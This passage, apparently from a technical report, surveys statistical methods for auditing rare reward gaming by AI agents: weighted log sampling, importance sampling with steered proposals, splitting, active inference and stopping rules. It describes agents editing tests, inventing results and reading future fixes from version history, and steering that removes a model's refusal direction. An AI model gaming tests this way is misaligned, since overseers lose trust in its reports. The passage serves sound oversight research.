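Recomputing the scores can be worse than losing them, because the resulting weights look valid even when they are wrong. Suppose the auditor finds a gamed output with a score of 0.005, adds it to the training data for the suspicion score, and rescores the log, which raises the output's score to 0.5. Its importance weight should be 663, but the new score gives 6.6. Retraining tends to raise the scores of the gamed outputs the audit found, which lowers their weights and therefore the estimate.

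Informal changes to the sample have a similar effect. If a reviewer skips long agent runs and takes the next output on the list instead, the inclusion probabilities of both long runs and other outputs change by unknown amounts.

Pinterest stores the sampled items, their weights, the threshold τ, and the versions of the prompt, policy and labelling model. When it updates the risk score, it draws samples using the old and new versions and checks that the two estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty. The estimates should differ mainly in the width of their intervals. An auditor with a small budget could seldom make this comparison, so the stored probabilities matter more.

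### Why 3/n fails for a clean weighted sample

As with a random sample, the usual interval has zero width when a weighted sample contains no cases, and it is also unreliable when the sample contains only a few. The National Academies report describes experiments by Neter and Loebbecke on accounts built from real audit data. They repeatedly sampled 100 items by value from one account in which 0.5% of items had errors. Intervals with a nominal confidence of 95.4% contained the true total only 17.5% of the time.

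The zero-failure bound of 3/n limits the chance that a single draw finds gaming, so it does not solve the problem. In a random sample that chance is the gaming rate, but in a sample weighted by score it is the gamed outputs' share of the log's total suspicion score. With 3,000 clean reviews in the running example, that share is at most 0.1%, or about 10 of the total score of 9,950. Twenty flagged outputs with scores of 0.5 each would account for it, as would 1,990 unflagged outputs with scores of 0.005 each. The clean sample therefore allows a gaming rate of 0.2%, twice the figure from 3/n. Financial auditors who sample by value have to make the same distinction, since their bound limits the share of dollars in incorrect items, not the share of items.

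A valid bound has to allow for gaming in the outputs that were least likely to be drawn. If π_min is the lowest inclusion probability in the log, an audit misses all of G gamed outputs with probability at most (1 − π_min)^G. Setting this equal to 5% gives

upper bound on the gaming rate ≈ 3 / (N · π_min)

For a random sample, π_min is n/N and the formula becomes 3/n. The bound can be far higher for a weighted sample. If 100,000 of the unflagged outputs had scores of 0.0001, it would be over 9%.

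In the original example, replacing n with Kish's effective sample size gives 3/1,523, or 0.2%. This is correct only because nearly all outputs there have the same importance weight. With the 100,000 low-scoring outputs, the effective sample size is about 269 and the substitution gives 1.1%, which is much too low. Survey statisticians often use a different effective sample size, based on the estimated variance of the rate. Its formula divides that variance by the variance of a random sample with the same estimated rate (Franco et al., 2014). *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Graubard and Korn, 1998) recommends a modified binomial interval for surveys where few positive cases are expected. But in a clean sample both variances are zero, so their ratio is undefined.

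Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, derive valid bounds for audits that use an AI system's scores to choose transactions. Their most efficient method requires a known limit on the ratio of each score to the true error, and they warn that without one the bounds can be very conservative. Scores for reward gaming can't meet this condition in practice, because a clean output has a true error of zero and its score would also have to be exactly zero. Scores that accurate would already identify all the gaming.

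Their alternative selects transactions by value alone, then uses the scores to adjust the estimate in proportion to how well scores and errors agree in the sample. When all outputs count equally, selecting by value is ordinary random sampling. The adjustment can help if the sample contains several gamed outputs, but if it contains none, there is no agreement between scores and errors to base the adjustment on.

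An auditor who wants both to find gamed outputs and to put an upper bound on their rate can reserve part of the budget for uniform random draws. If 1,500 of the 3,000 reviews are reserved, every output has an inclusion probability of at least 0.15%, so each gamed output found represents at most 667 outputs in the estimate. If the whole sample is clean, the upper bound on the rate is 0.2%, regardless of the scores of any gamed outputs.

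## Importance sampling with newly generated outputs

A log contains only the gaming that has already happened. An auditor who can run the model can alter a copy so that it games more often, generate new outputs from the copy, and correct for the alteration. In this method, called importance sampling, the altered copy is the proposal model and the model under audit is the target model. The correction resembles the weighting of logged outputs, but it uses each output's probability under the two models instead of inclusion probabilities.

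### Likelihood-ratio weights

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole output. For a particular prompt, let T(x) be the probability that the target model writes output x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal model does. Let h(x) be 1 if x is gamed and 0 if it is clean. The gaming rate for that prompt is

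p = Σ T(x) · h(x)

where the sum runs over every possible output. There are far too many outputs to add up, so the auditor draws k of them from the proposal model and computes

p̂ = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · T(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The importance weight T(x)/q(x) is the likelihood ratio. The estimate is unbiased because the proposal writes x with probability q(x), so the average contribution of one draw is

Σ q(x) · [T(x)/q(x)] · h(x) = Σ T(x) · h(x) = p

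The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero for every gamed output the target can produce. T(x) must also be computed with the deployment settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen.

Suppose the target games a prompt in 1 output in 10,000, and the proposal makes every gamed output 2,000 times as likely. One draw in five from the proposal is then gamed, and each gamed draw has a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about 200 gamed outputs, so the estimate is (200 × 1/2,000) / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its relative standard error is about 6%. Matching that precision with outputs sampled from the target would take 2.5 million reviews.

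The best possible proposal writes only gamed outputs, in the same proportions as the target does:

q(x) = T(x) · h(x) / p

Every draw then has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the answer with no variance. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p, but it shows what a good one has to achieve. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the variance of the estimate into two parts:

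Var(p̂) = (p²/k) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are gamed, and D is a chi-squared distance between the proposal's mix of gamed outputs and the target's. In the example above, r is 0.2 and D is zero. Altering the model more strongly usually raises both, so the variance falls at first and then rises.

A low D is hard to achieve with long outputs because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the proposal gives each token of a 200-token gamed output 5% less probability than the target does, the output's weight is about 28,500.

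### Steered proposals

Angell, Singhal and colleagues used this approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) to estimate how often five safety-trained open-weight models give harmful replies. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without wording designed to defeat the safety training, and had a judge model score the replies.

Ordinary sampling showed why one reply per request is a poor test. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these cases may be mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 clean replies, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if every reply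 were clean.

Angell and colleagues built their proposals with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests, found a direction associated with refusal, and partly removed it. A strongly steered model complies more often, but it may write replies that the target would almost never write. Two adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target:

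- Mixing draws each token from a blend of the two models, (1 − α) times the steered model's probabilities plus α times the target's. No single token can then have a ratio above 1/α, although the product over many tokens still can.
- Switching lets the steered model write only the first few tokens and has the target finish the reply. The later tokens have a ratio of exactly 1 and add nothing to the spread of the weights.

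Switching works well for refusals, which are usually apparent from the opening words. It would help less with an agent that edits its tests an hour into a task.

They chose the steering strength, mixing share and switching point with the cross-entropy method. Using 10% of the requests, they generated replies under randomly chosen settings and weighted each harmful reply by its likelihood ratio. They then picked the settings with the highest weighted average of log q(x) over the harmful replies, which brings the proposal as close to the ideal one as its design allows. They used the resulting proposal for all the requests.

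With 1,000 replies per request, most estimates were close to reference values from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

The saving is better established for probabilities well above 1 in 1,000 than for the rarer ones that motivate the method. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 replies contains one harmful reply on average, and the resulting estimate has a relative standard error of 100%. Such a sample contains no harmful replies 37% of the time, and the comparison leaves out requests whose reference value was zero. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%.

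The same approach worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for invented facts, each tested on 20 leading questions with two models. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

### Under-coverage

A proposal can produce plenty of gamed outputs and still give a badly wrong estimate because of under-coverage, which means it seldom produces some kind of gaming that the target does produce. Suppose that, on one prompt, a model edits the tests (method A) with probability 0.00006 and invents a result (method B) with probability 0.00004, so the gaming rate is 0.0001. The auditor built the proposal from examples of edited tests.

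| | Target probability | Proposal probability | Importance weight | Expected finds in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.00006 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 100 |
| Method B | 0.00004 | 0.000001 | 40 | 0.001 |

In 999 audits out of 1,000, the sample contains no case of method B. The estimate is then about 0.00006, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.000049 to 0.000071, which excludes the true rate. In the remaining audit, one case of method B adds 40/1,000 and raises the estimate to 4%, about 400 times the true rate. The average estimate over all audits equals the true rate exactly, but the true standard error is about 0.0013, over 200 times the figure calculated from a typical sample.

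The usual checks don't reveal the problem. About 100 gamed outputs with equal weights have an effective sample size of about 100, the highest possible. The weights of all draws, including clean ones, should average 1, but without method B they fall short by only 0.00004. *Iterative Unalignment* notes that, in general, observed weights cannot establish that the proposal covers outputs the sample missed. Taking more draws helps very slowly, since a 95% chance of seeing method B requires 3 million draws from the proposal, compared with 75,000 from the unaltered target.

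For example, Angell and colleagues estimate a 5-in-a-trillion probability that Phi-4 gives a harmful reply to a request about making someone feel inferior. Because they drew at most 1,000 replies from the proposal, every harmful reply in the sample must have been at least 200 million times as likely under the proposal as under Phi-4. The estimate therefore counts only replies that Phi-4 would practically never write. Other harmful replies might have a far higher total probability under Phi-4, and 10,000 replies sampled directly from it would be far too few to rule that out.

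Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, measured under-coverage. They tuned proposals to produce very toxic stories from a small model, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the original threshold, the steered proposal's estimate was within 3.2% of the reference. At the lowest threshold, the reference was 0.0289% and the estimate was 0.0121%, or 58% too low. The estimate from a second proposal method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, was 61% too low. The reference was based on about 300 toxic stories, so chance can't explain errors this large.

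An auditor can limit the damage by drawing half of the outputs from the unaltered target and calculating every weight from the combined distribution, ½T(x) + ½q(x), so that no weight can exceed 2. In the example, a case of method B would then raise the estimate to 0.2% instead of 4%. The standard error would fall to 0.00028, only slightly below the 0.00032 from 1,000 ordinary draws, and 98% of audits would still miss method B.

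A lower bound is easier to defend than an upper bound. The estimate can't be negative and averages p, so it exceeds 20p at most 5% of the time. Dividing it by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, here 0.000003, even if the proposal missed some gaming outputs. An upper bound needs draws from the target, and 500 draws with no gaming would lower the bound only to 0.6%. Importance sampling is much better at showing that a known kind of gaming occurs, and roughly how often, than at showing that gaming in general is rare.

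### Training the proposal

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour to calculate a steering direction, and harmful replies to tune the settings. Both may be hard to obtain if the behaviour is extremely rare. *Iterative Unalignment* trains a proposal without either, by changing the model's weights to maximise a surrogate, a signal that gives some credit even to outputs in which the event does not occur. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate might be the probability that the agent issues a delete command.

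A surrogate that also rewards harmless outputs wastes some draws, but one that omits a way the event can occur is more damaging because it causes under-coverage. The training therefore penalizes moving the next-token probabilities away from the original model's. This penalty increases when the effective sample size of the observed weights falls below a target.

The study tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most were the appearance of a chosen word in a text of 10 to 50 tokens, because the models' next-token probabilities give accurate reference values for such events, down to one in a billion. For words with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token texts, importance sampling needed about 1,100 draws to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Training used another 38,400 texts per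 event. With all computing time included, importance sampling was about 950 times as efficient.

The gain disappears for less extreme events. One test required three specific words to appear in any order within ten tokens, which happened about 1 time in 5,000, the gaming rate in the running example. The trained proposal needed 384 draws instead of about 15,000, but with training included it used more than four times as much computing time as ordinary sampling. Training also requires checking every text for the event. A program can check for words, but a budget of 3,000 manual reviews would not cover 38,400 outputs.

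### Splitting without a proposal

Liu and colleagues propose weighted ensemble sampling, which draws every token from the original model. The method starts many replies at once and pauses them at fixed checkpoints, where it copies the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event and drops some of the others. Physicists developed such splitting methods to simulate rare molecular events.

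Suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look suspicious. The method sorts them into an ordinary group with a total weight of 0.98 and a suspicious group with a total weight of 0.02. It then resamples 50 replies from each group. The ordinary replies each get a weight of 0.98/50, or 0.0196, and the suspicious ones each get 0.02/50, or 0.0004. All 100 continue to the next checkpoint. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the replies in which the event occurred.

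Each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups. Poor groups only increase the variance. Liu and colleagues grouped early prefixes by the model's hidden activations and later ones by a toxicity score, because outputs seldom look toxic after only a few words.

The measured gains were modest. For one story prompt, the reference probability of a toxic story was 0.00124%. The best grouping was as precise as ordinary sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples, while using the toxicity score throughout was worse than ordinary sampling. Over 40 repetitions with 14,336 samples each, estimates from the best grouping averaged 0.00129% with a standard deviation of 0.00200%. Steering made the estimate less precise, with a standard deviation of 0.00372% compared with about 0.0029% for ordinary sampling. The reference is based on only 13 toxic stories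 in about a million, so small differences between it and each method's average are meaningless.

Splitting was less affected than the proposals when Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold. Its estimates stayed within about 14% of the reference, and within about 3% when the early groups used hidden activations. Apart from randomly removing prefixes, splitting never makes an output less likely than the original model does, so the sample stays valid when the definition of the event changes. But it can't help much with gaming that gives no sign until the last few tokens.

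### Rare events over random inputs

Research on estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton studied how often a random input would make a model choose a particular rare token. Their model always chose the most likely next token, so the randomness came only from the input, not from sampling outputs.

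Two of their methods apply importance sampling to inputs. They search for inputs that favour the rare token and reweight them. A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, works on activations, the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token. It splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns n recorded activations into n² artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

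*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The input searches often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zero estimates but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

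The paper's own method applies splitting to activations. It sets a series of thresholds for how close the rare token is to being the model's first choice, and estimates the chance of passing each threshold given that the previous one was passed. Nine steps with a 10% chance each would give a probability of one in a billion. At each step the method discards activations below the threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies slightly at random. Its estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition but more scattered. Both methods are biased. The splitting method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and where the fit was poor in the tails, some estimates were far too low. It also produces artificial activations instead of outputs that a reviewer could read.

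*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and replies. RareTrap converts random numbers into prompts using a separate open model's token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens), then applies splitting to the prompts. If it keeps the most extreme 10% at each of three steps, and 25 of the last 100 prompts reach the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.25, or 0.025%. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies.

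Reply length suits this method because it can rank prompts even when the replies are far below the final threshold. A verdict of gamed or clean provides no such ranking, so the auditor would need a suspicion score that rises as prompts come closer to causing gaming. The prompts are also artificial, and the estimate depends on which open model generates them. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled comparisons and do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

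They also cite Five-Nines (Kim et al., 2026), which studies rare outcomes over a distribution of inputs. "Five nines" is an engineering term for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, establishing that level of reliability with ordinary random testing takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

### From one prompt to all traffic

The gaming rate in deployment is the average of the per-prompt rates, weighted by how often users send each prompt. The auditor can estimate it without estimating each prompt's rate accurately, by drawing prompts at random from real traffic, generating one output for each from the proposal, and averaging the importance-weighted results.

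This helps less when gaming is concentrated in a few prompts. If every prompt has a gaming rate of 0.02%, a good proposal can produce hundreds of gamed outputs in 3,000 draws. But the overall rate is also 0.02% if only 1 prompt in 1,000 is vulnerable and the model games it 20% of the time. A sample of 3,000 prompts then contains three vulnerable prompts on average. Even a perfect proposal, which gamed all three and none of the others, would give a relative standard error of 58%, compared with 129% for ordinary sampling. The variance is only five times lower because the proposal makes gaming more likely on a vulnerable prompt but doesn't make vulnerable prompts more common in the sample.

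Rewording a request can greatly change how often it draws a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies sampled for each version, 11% of the originals drew a harmful reply from that model, compared with 61% of their worst rewrites.

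A company may also want to know how bad the worst prompt will be once it has far more users. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose gaming rate is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their rewrites and accurately predicted the worst rates in the other 70%. This was an easy test because a random split puts rewrites of the same requests in both parts.

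In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce a behavior when a model receives many more queries than the test set contains. They estimate this probability for each test prompt, model the distribution of the highest estimates, and extrapolate to rarer prompts. Extreme value theory justifies the extrapolation. Under suitable conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three known families of distribution after rescaling, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

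Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a gaming rate above 1 in a million, 10 have a rate above 1 in 100,000, and 1 has a rate above 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the threshold makes prompts above it ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, 1 prompt in a million has a gaming rate above 10%, and a random sample of a million prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one.

The forecast assumes that the pattern among the worst test prompts continues beyond them, and that deployment prompts come from the same distribution. If the test set contains no coding tasks with editable tests, its highest rates are no guide to the rates on such tasks. Jones and colleagues had to use a proxy, because estimating each prompt's risk by repeated sampling would have taken too much compute. They measured the probability of a specific prewritten reply, which would miss gaming that takes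 any other form. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead, but any under-coverage would then carry over into the forecast.

### Access, scope and evidence

| Source | What varies at random | Access needed | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Model weights and examples of the behaviour | Harmful replies, sycophancy, invented facts |
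| *Iterative Unalignment* | Continuations of one prompt | Model weights and a trainable surrogate | Chosen words, profanity |
| Liu and colleagues | Replies to one prompt | Ability to continue partial replies, plus hidden activations for the best version | Toxic stories, harmful replies |
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs from a defined distribution | Model internals | A single next token |
| *Proper Evaluation* | Inputs from a defined distribution | Model internals | A single next token |
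| Eshra and colleagues | Artificial prompts | Prompts and replies only | Very long or repetitive replies |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts from a defined population | Probabilities of chosen replies | Harmful replies, by proxy |

None of these studies measured reward gaming or long agent runs, and none estimated an average rate across real deployment traffic. To estimate such a rate, OpenAI replayed production conversations instead of altering the model.

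For most of these methods, an outside auditor would need the company's cooperation, since the weights of the leading commercial models are not public. A company auditing its own model could build a simple proposal by adding a system prompt that stresses passing the tests above everything else, then calculate each output's probability with and without that prompt. Angell and colleagues list prompting as one way to make a proposal.

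In principle, the formula extends to agents. Angell and colleagues give a version for multi-turn conversations, in which the weight is the product of the ratios for everything the model wrote. User messages and tool results add no ratio, provided they depend only on what came before and not on which model is running.

Run length is the main obstacle. The coding agents that Desai and colleagues studied wrote about 150,000 tokens per run. If a proposal gave each of those tokens 0.01% less probability than the target did, the run's weight would be over three million. Switching to the proposal for only a few important steps would keep the probability ratio at 1 for most tokens, but the auditor would have to know where gaming is likely to start. Splitting avoids these ratios, but copying a half-finished run means copying its files, its running programs and any other state the agent has changed.

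## Adaptive sampling and stopping rules

The sampling designs for logged outputs fix the number of reviews and each output's chance of review before review begins, but reviewers often want to change the plan as they go. Someone who has just caught an agent editing its tests will want to read similar runs next, and a team that has found three cases may decide to stop. Both decisions depend on earlier findings and can bias the estimated gaming rate unless the calculation allows for them.

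### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine predictions for every output with reviews of a few. First, a model predicts each output's label, f(x), as 1 for gamed or 0 for clean. The model's uncertainty then sets the probability of review, π(x). For a yes-or-no label they measure uncertainty as 2 · min(q, 1 − q), where q is the predicted probability of gaming, and scale the results to fit the budget. Finally, the reviewed labels correct the predictions:

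p̂ = (1/N) · Σ [f(xᵢ) + ξᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/π(xᵢ)]

The sum runs over all N outputs in the log, yᵢ is the true label, and ξᵢ is 1 if the auditor reviews output i and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π(xᵢ), as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, makes the estimate unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as every review probability is above zero.

Suppose a predictor labels 150 outputs as gamed in a log of one million. Of these, 130 are gamed and 20 are false alarms, and the predictor misses another 70 gamed outputs. The auditor reviews each of the 150 with probability 50% and every other output with probability 0.29%, for about 3,000 reviews in all. To estimate the number of gamed outputs, the auditor starts at 150, subtracts 2 for each false alarm found, and adds 342 for each missed case found. On average these corrections are −20 and +70, which gives the true total of 200. The standard error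 of the estimated rate is 0.0155%, compared with 0.0258% for 3,000 random reviews, and nearly all of it comes from the 70 missed cases. In about four audits in five, the auditor finds none of the missed cases and estimates a total near 130.

A predictor this decisive may not exist. In the running example, even flagged outputs have only a 1.6% chance of being gamed, so the most likely label for every output is "clean". All the predictions are then zero, and the formula reduces to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

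The uncertainty measure is also poorly suited to rare gaming. Zrnic and Candès prove that the best review probability is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error. When every prediction is zero, the typical error is √q, but their measure is proportional to q. With accurate values of q, sampling in proportion to their measure would allocate 2,400 reviews to flagged outputs and 600 to unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.0258%, no better than random sampling. They recommend mixing the rule with uniform sampling to avoid very small review probabilities. Here, an even mixture gives about 1,215 flagged and 1,785 unflagged reviews and lowers the standard error to 0.0153%, close to the 0.0138% from Neyman allocation.

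In the sequential version, the auditor works through the log in order and retrains the predictor as labels arrive. The estimate remains unbiased because the auditor fixes each output's prediction and review probability before learning its label. As in weighted sampling, the auditor has to store both values when fixing them.

Zrnic and Candès tested the method on a survey of US adults about the candidates' messaging after the 2020 presidential election. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging, the method needed over 85% fewer labels than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling with predictions, so most of the reduction came from the predictions. When the predictor was trained on just ten people, choosing labels by uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random. When the predictor was retrained after every 100 responses, choosing by uncertainty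 needed about 30% fewer labels than random choice.

These gains are unlikely to carry over to a gaming rate of 1 in 5,000. Approval is a common answer that background information helps to predict, and every batch of 100 responses contains many examples, whereas a random batch of 100 outputs from the log has only a 2% chance of containing a gamed one. The usual confidence intervals also require that no single review dominate the variance, but a missed case that adds 342 to a count of 200 dominates it.

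### Robust sampling and confident errors

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address the danger of doing worse than uniform sampling. They start with an uncertainty-based rule π and move it some distance ρ towards the uniform rule, where ρ runs from 0 to 1. They recommend a geometric path:

π_ρ(x) ∝ π(x)^(1−ρ) · π_uniform^ρ

Since π_uniform is the same for every output, this means raising the original probabilities to the power 1 − ρ and rescaling them. At ρ = 1/2, the new probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the original ones, which in the running example gives the Neyman allocation.

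To choose ρ, they label everything in an initial "burn-in" sample and use those labels to model where the predictor makes mistakes. They then pick the ρ with the lowest estimated variance. Because this model may be wrong, they can also minimise the worst variance over a set of possible errors in it. A larger set moves the rule closer to uniform sampling. They choose the set's size by cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out labels. In large samples, if the estimated ρ approaches the best one, the variance is no higher than under either starting rule. In their experiments on surveys, census data and text labelling, the robust version was essentially never worse than uniform sampling, while the ordinary version often was. They caution that a badly chosen set of errors can leave the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it.

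In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) also call active inference brittle when the uncertainty estimates are noisy. Their method learns a smooth curve that maps uncertainty to review probability, instead of assuming the two are proportional. On chest X-rays, it was as precise as random sampling would be with nearly three times as many labels.

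Neither method solves the problem of a predictor that is confidently wrong about an unknown kind of gaming. Suppose 50 of the 200 gamed outputs use a trick that is new to the predictor, and it rates them so likely to be clean that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of review. Almost every audit then misses all 50. An even mixture of this rule and uniform sampling still misses all 50 in 93% of audits, and uniform sampling alone does so in 86%. A guarantee of doing no worse than uniform sampling therefore offers little protection here.

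The burn-in sample is unlikely to expose the trick either. In 90% of audits, 500 random outputs contain no gaming of any kind. A predictor that calls every output clean would then appear to make no mistakes, even under cross-validation on the same labels.

### Searching for new kinds of gaming

An auditor looking for an unknown form of reward gaming can give up unbiased sampling and read the strangest outputs first. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for this, which compares groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same benchmark, on the assumption that misbehaviour is often more common in one group than in the others.

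A language model first summarises each action an agent took, leaving out details such as file names. The tool converts the summaries into points on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. It calculates where one group's points are denser than those of the others, then ranks that group's actions for human review, favouring dense, distinctive regions and points far from those already selected.

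Zhong and colleagues measured how far down the list the first confirmed misbehaviour appeared, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Test | Misbehaviour | Position in Hodoscope's order | Position in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, a code-writing benchmark | Recovering the original code from the version history | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, coding tasks with no honest solution | Editing the tests | 4 | 91 |
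| iQuest-Coder on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark | Reading future fixes in the version history | 3 | 29 |

The Commit0 flaw was previously unknown. After the maintainers removed the version history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A search that compares groups can find misbehaviour that a grader misses because the search doesn't need a description of what to look for. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent retrieving a fix from the version history, the model called this a routine step until they gave it the report describing the exploit.

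When Hodoscope ranks the actions, the position of the first find carries almost no information about the rate of misbehaviour. In random order, the average wait for a first find is about 1/p, where p is the rate. Misbehaving actions made up 1.1% of the ImpossibleBench group, so the average wait would be about 91 actions, as the table shows. Applying the same formula to Hodoscope's first find, at position 4, would give a rate of 25%, about 23 times too high. That position depends on how distinctive the behaviour is and how tightly its examples cluster. Weighting cannot correct the estimate, because Hodoscope ranks actions by a fixed rule and those below the reviewer's stopping point have no known chance of selection.

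The speed also depends on favourable conditions. The positions count only actions from the group known to contain the problem, but an auditor might have to search several groups. Zhong and colleagues warn that a behaviour found in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that the advantage shrinks if every group misbehaves equally often. The rarest of these behaviours occurred in 1.1% of actions, which is 55 times the rate of gaming per output in the running example.

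An auditor can still use search and estimation in the same audit by keeping their samples separate. Suppose the auditor reads 500 outputs during the search and finds 12 gamed ones. The auditor counts those 12 exactly, removes all 500 from the log, and spends the other 2,500 reviews on a random sample of what remains. If that sample contains no gamed outputs, the 95% upper bound on further gamed outputs is about 1,200, or 0.12% of the log. The auditor can follow any hunch during the search without invalidating this bound, because the second sample is drawn at random from whatever remains.

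### Limiting the share that escapes review

Some companies may care less about measuring gaming than about catching it before it reaches users. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who can correct any reviewed output. They aim to keep the share of errors that escape review near a chosen target, α, with as few reviews as possible. In an audit for gaming, an error is a gamed output, and their score measures confidence that an output is clean.

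Their simplest method reviews every output whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small probability γ. After each error it finds, it moves the threshold by

η · (1 − π − α)/π

where η is a step size and π is the probability with which that output was due for review. With α = 10% and γ = 1%, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 89η, so the expert reviews more. An error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.1η. Spot-check finds have such a large effect because each stands for about 100 errors above the threshold. The two movements balance when 10% of errors escape.

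The method works however unreliable the confidence scores are, but its guarantee depends on G, the expected number of gamed outputs. The share that escapes detection is within (1/η + 1/γ)/G of the target. In the running example, where G is 200, spot-checking γ = 0.3% of the log, or about 3,000 outputs, makes 1/γ equal to 333. The margin then exceeds 100 percentage points, so the guarantee is uninformative. Setting γ = 10% and η = 0.1 reduces the margin to 10 points but requires about 100,000 spot checks.

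Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may be weak when errors are rare. They offer a version that limits unreviewed errors as a share of all outputs, but it doesn't help with a small audit. With a target of 0.01%, spot checks of 0.3% and the same step size, it guarantees a rate of at most 0.044%, which is higher than the running example's rate of 0.02% with no reviews.

The measured results come from much easier conditions, in two collections of replies to harmful requests where 30% and 21% of replies were unsafe. The share of unsafe replies that went unreviewed stayed close to the target, though two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on the second collection. The theory also assumes that the expert is always right.

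### Stopping at a find

An auditor who reads random outputs until the first gamed one appears, on review n, might report a rate of 1/n. This is a serious overestimate on average. The chance that the first find comes on review k is p(1 − p)^(k−1), so the average report is

p · [1 + (1 − p)/2 + (1 − p)²/3 + …] = p/(1 − p) · ln(1/p)

For a true rate of 1 in 5,000, the average reported rate is about 8.5 times the true rate. Early finds cause most of the error. One audit in 5,000 finds gaming on its first review and reports a rate of 100%, and these audits alone add 1 in 5,000 to the average, which is as much as the true rate. Limiting the audit to 3,000 reviews and reporting zero when they are all clean only lowers the average to 8.1 times the true rate.

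Haldane published a correction in 1945 for a plan that stops after k finds, where k is at least 2. As Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, gives it, the unbiased estimate after n reviews is

p̂ = (k − 1)/(n − 1)

The first output reviewed is gamed with probability p. If the audit stops at its kth find, on review n, the other k − 1 finds are equally likely to be anywhere among the first n − 1 reviews, so the chance that the first review was a find is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Averaged over all the ways the audit could end, this chance must equal p, so (k − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p.

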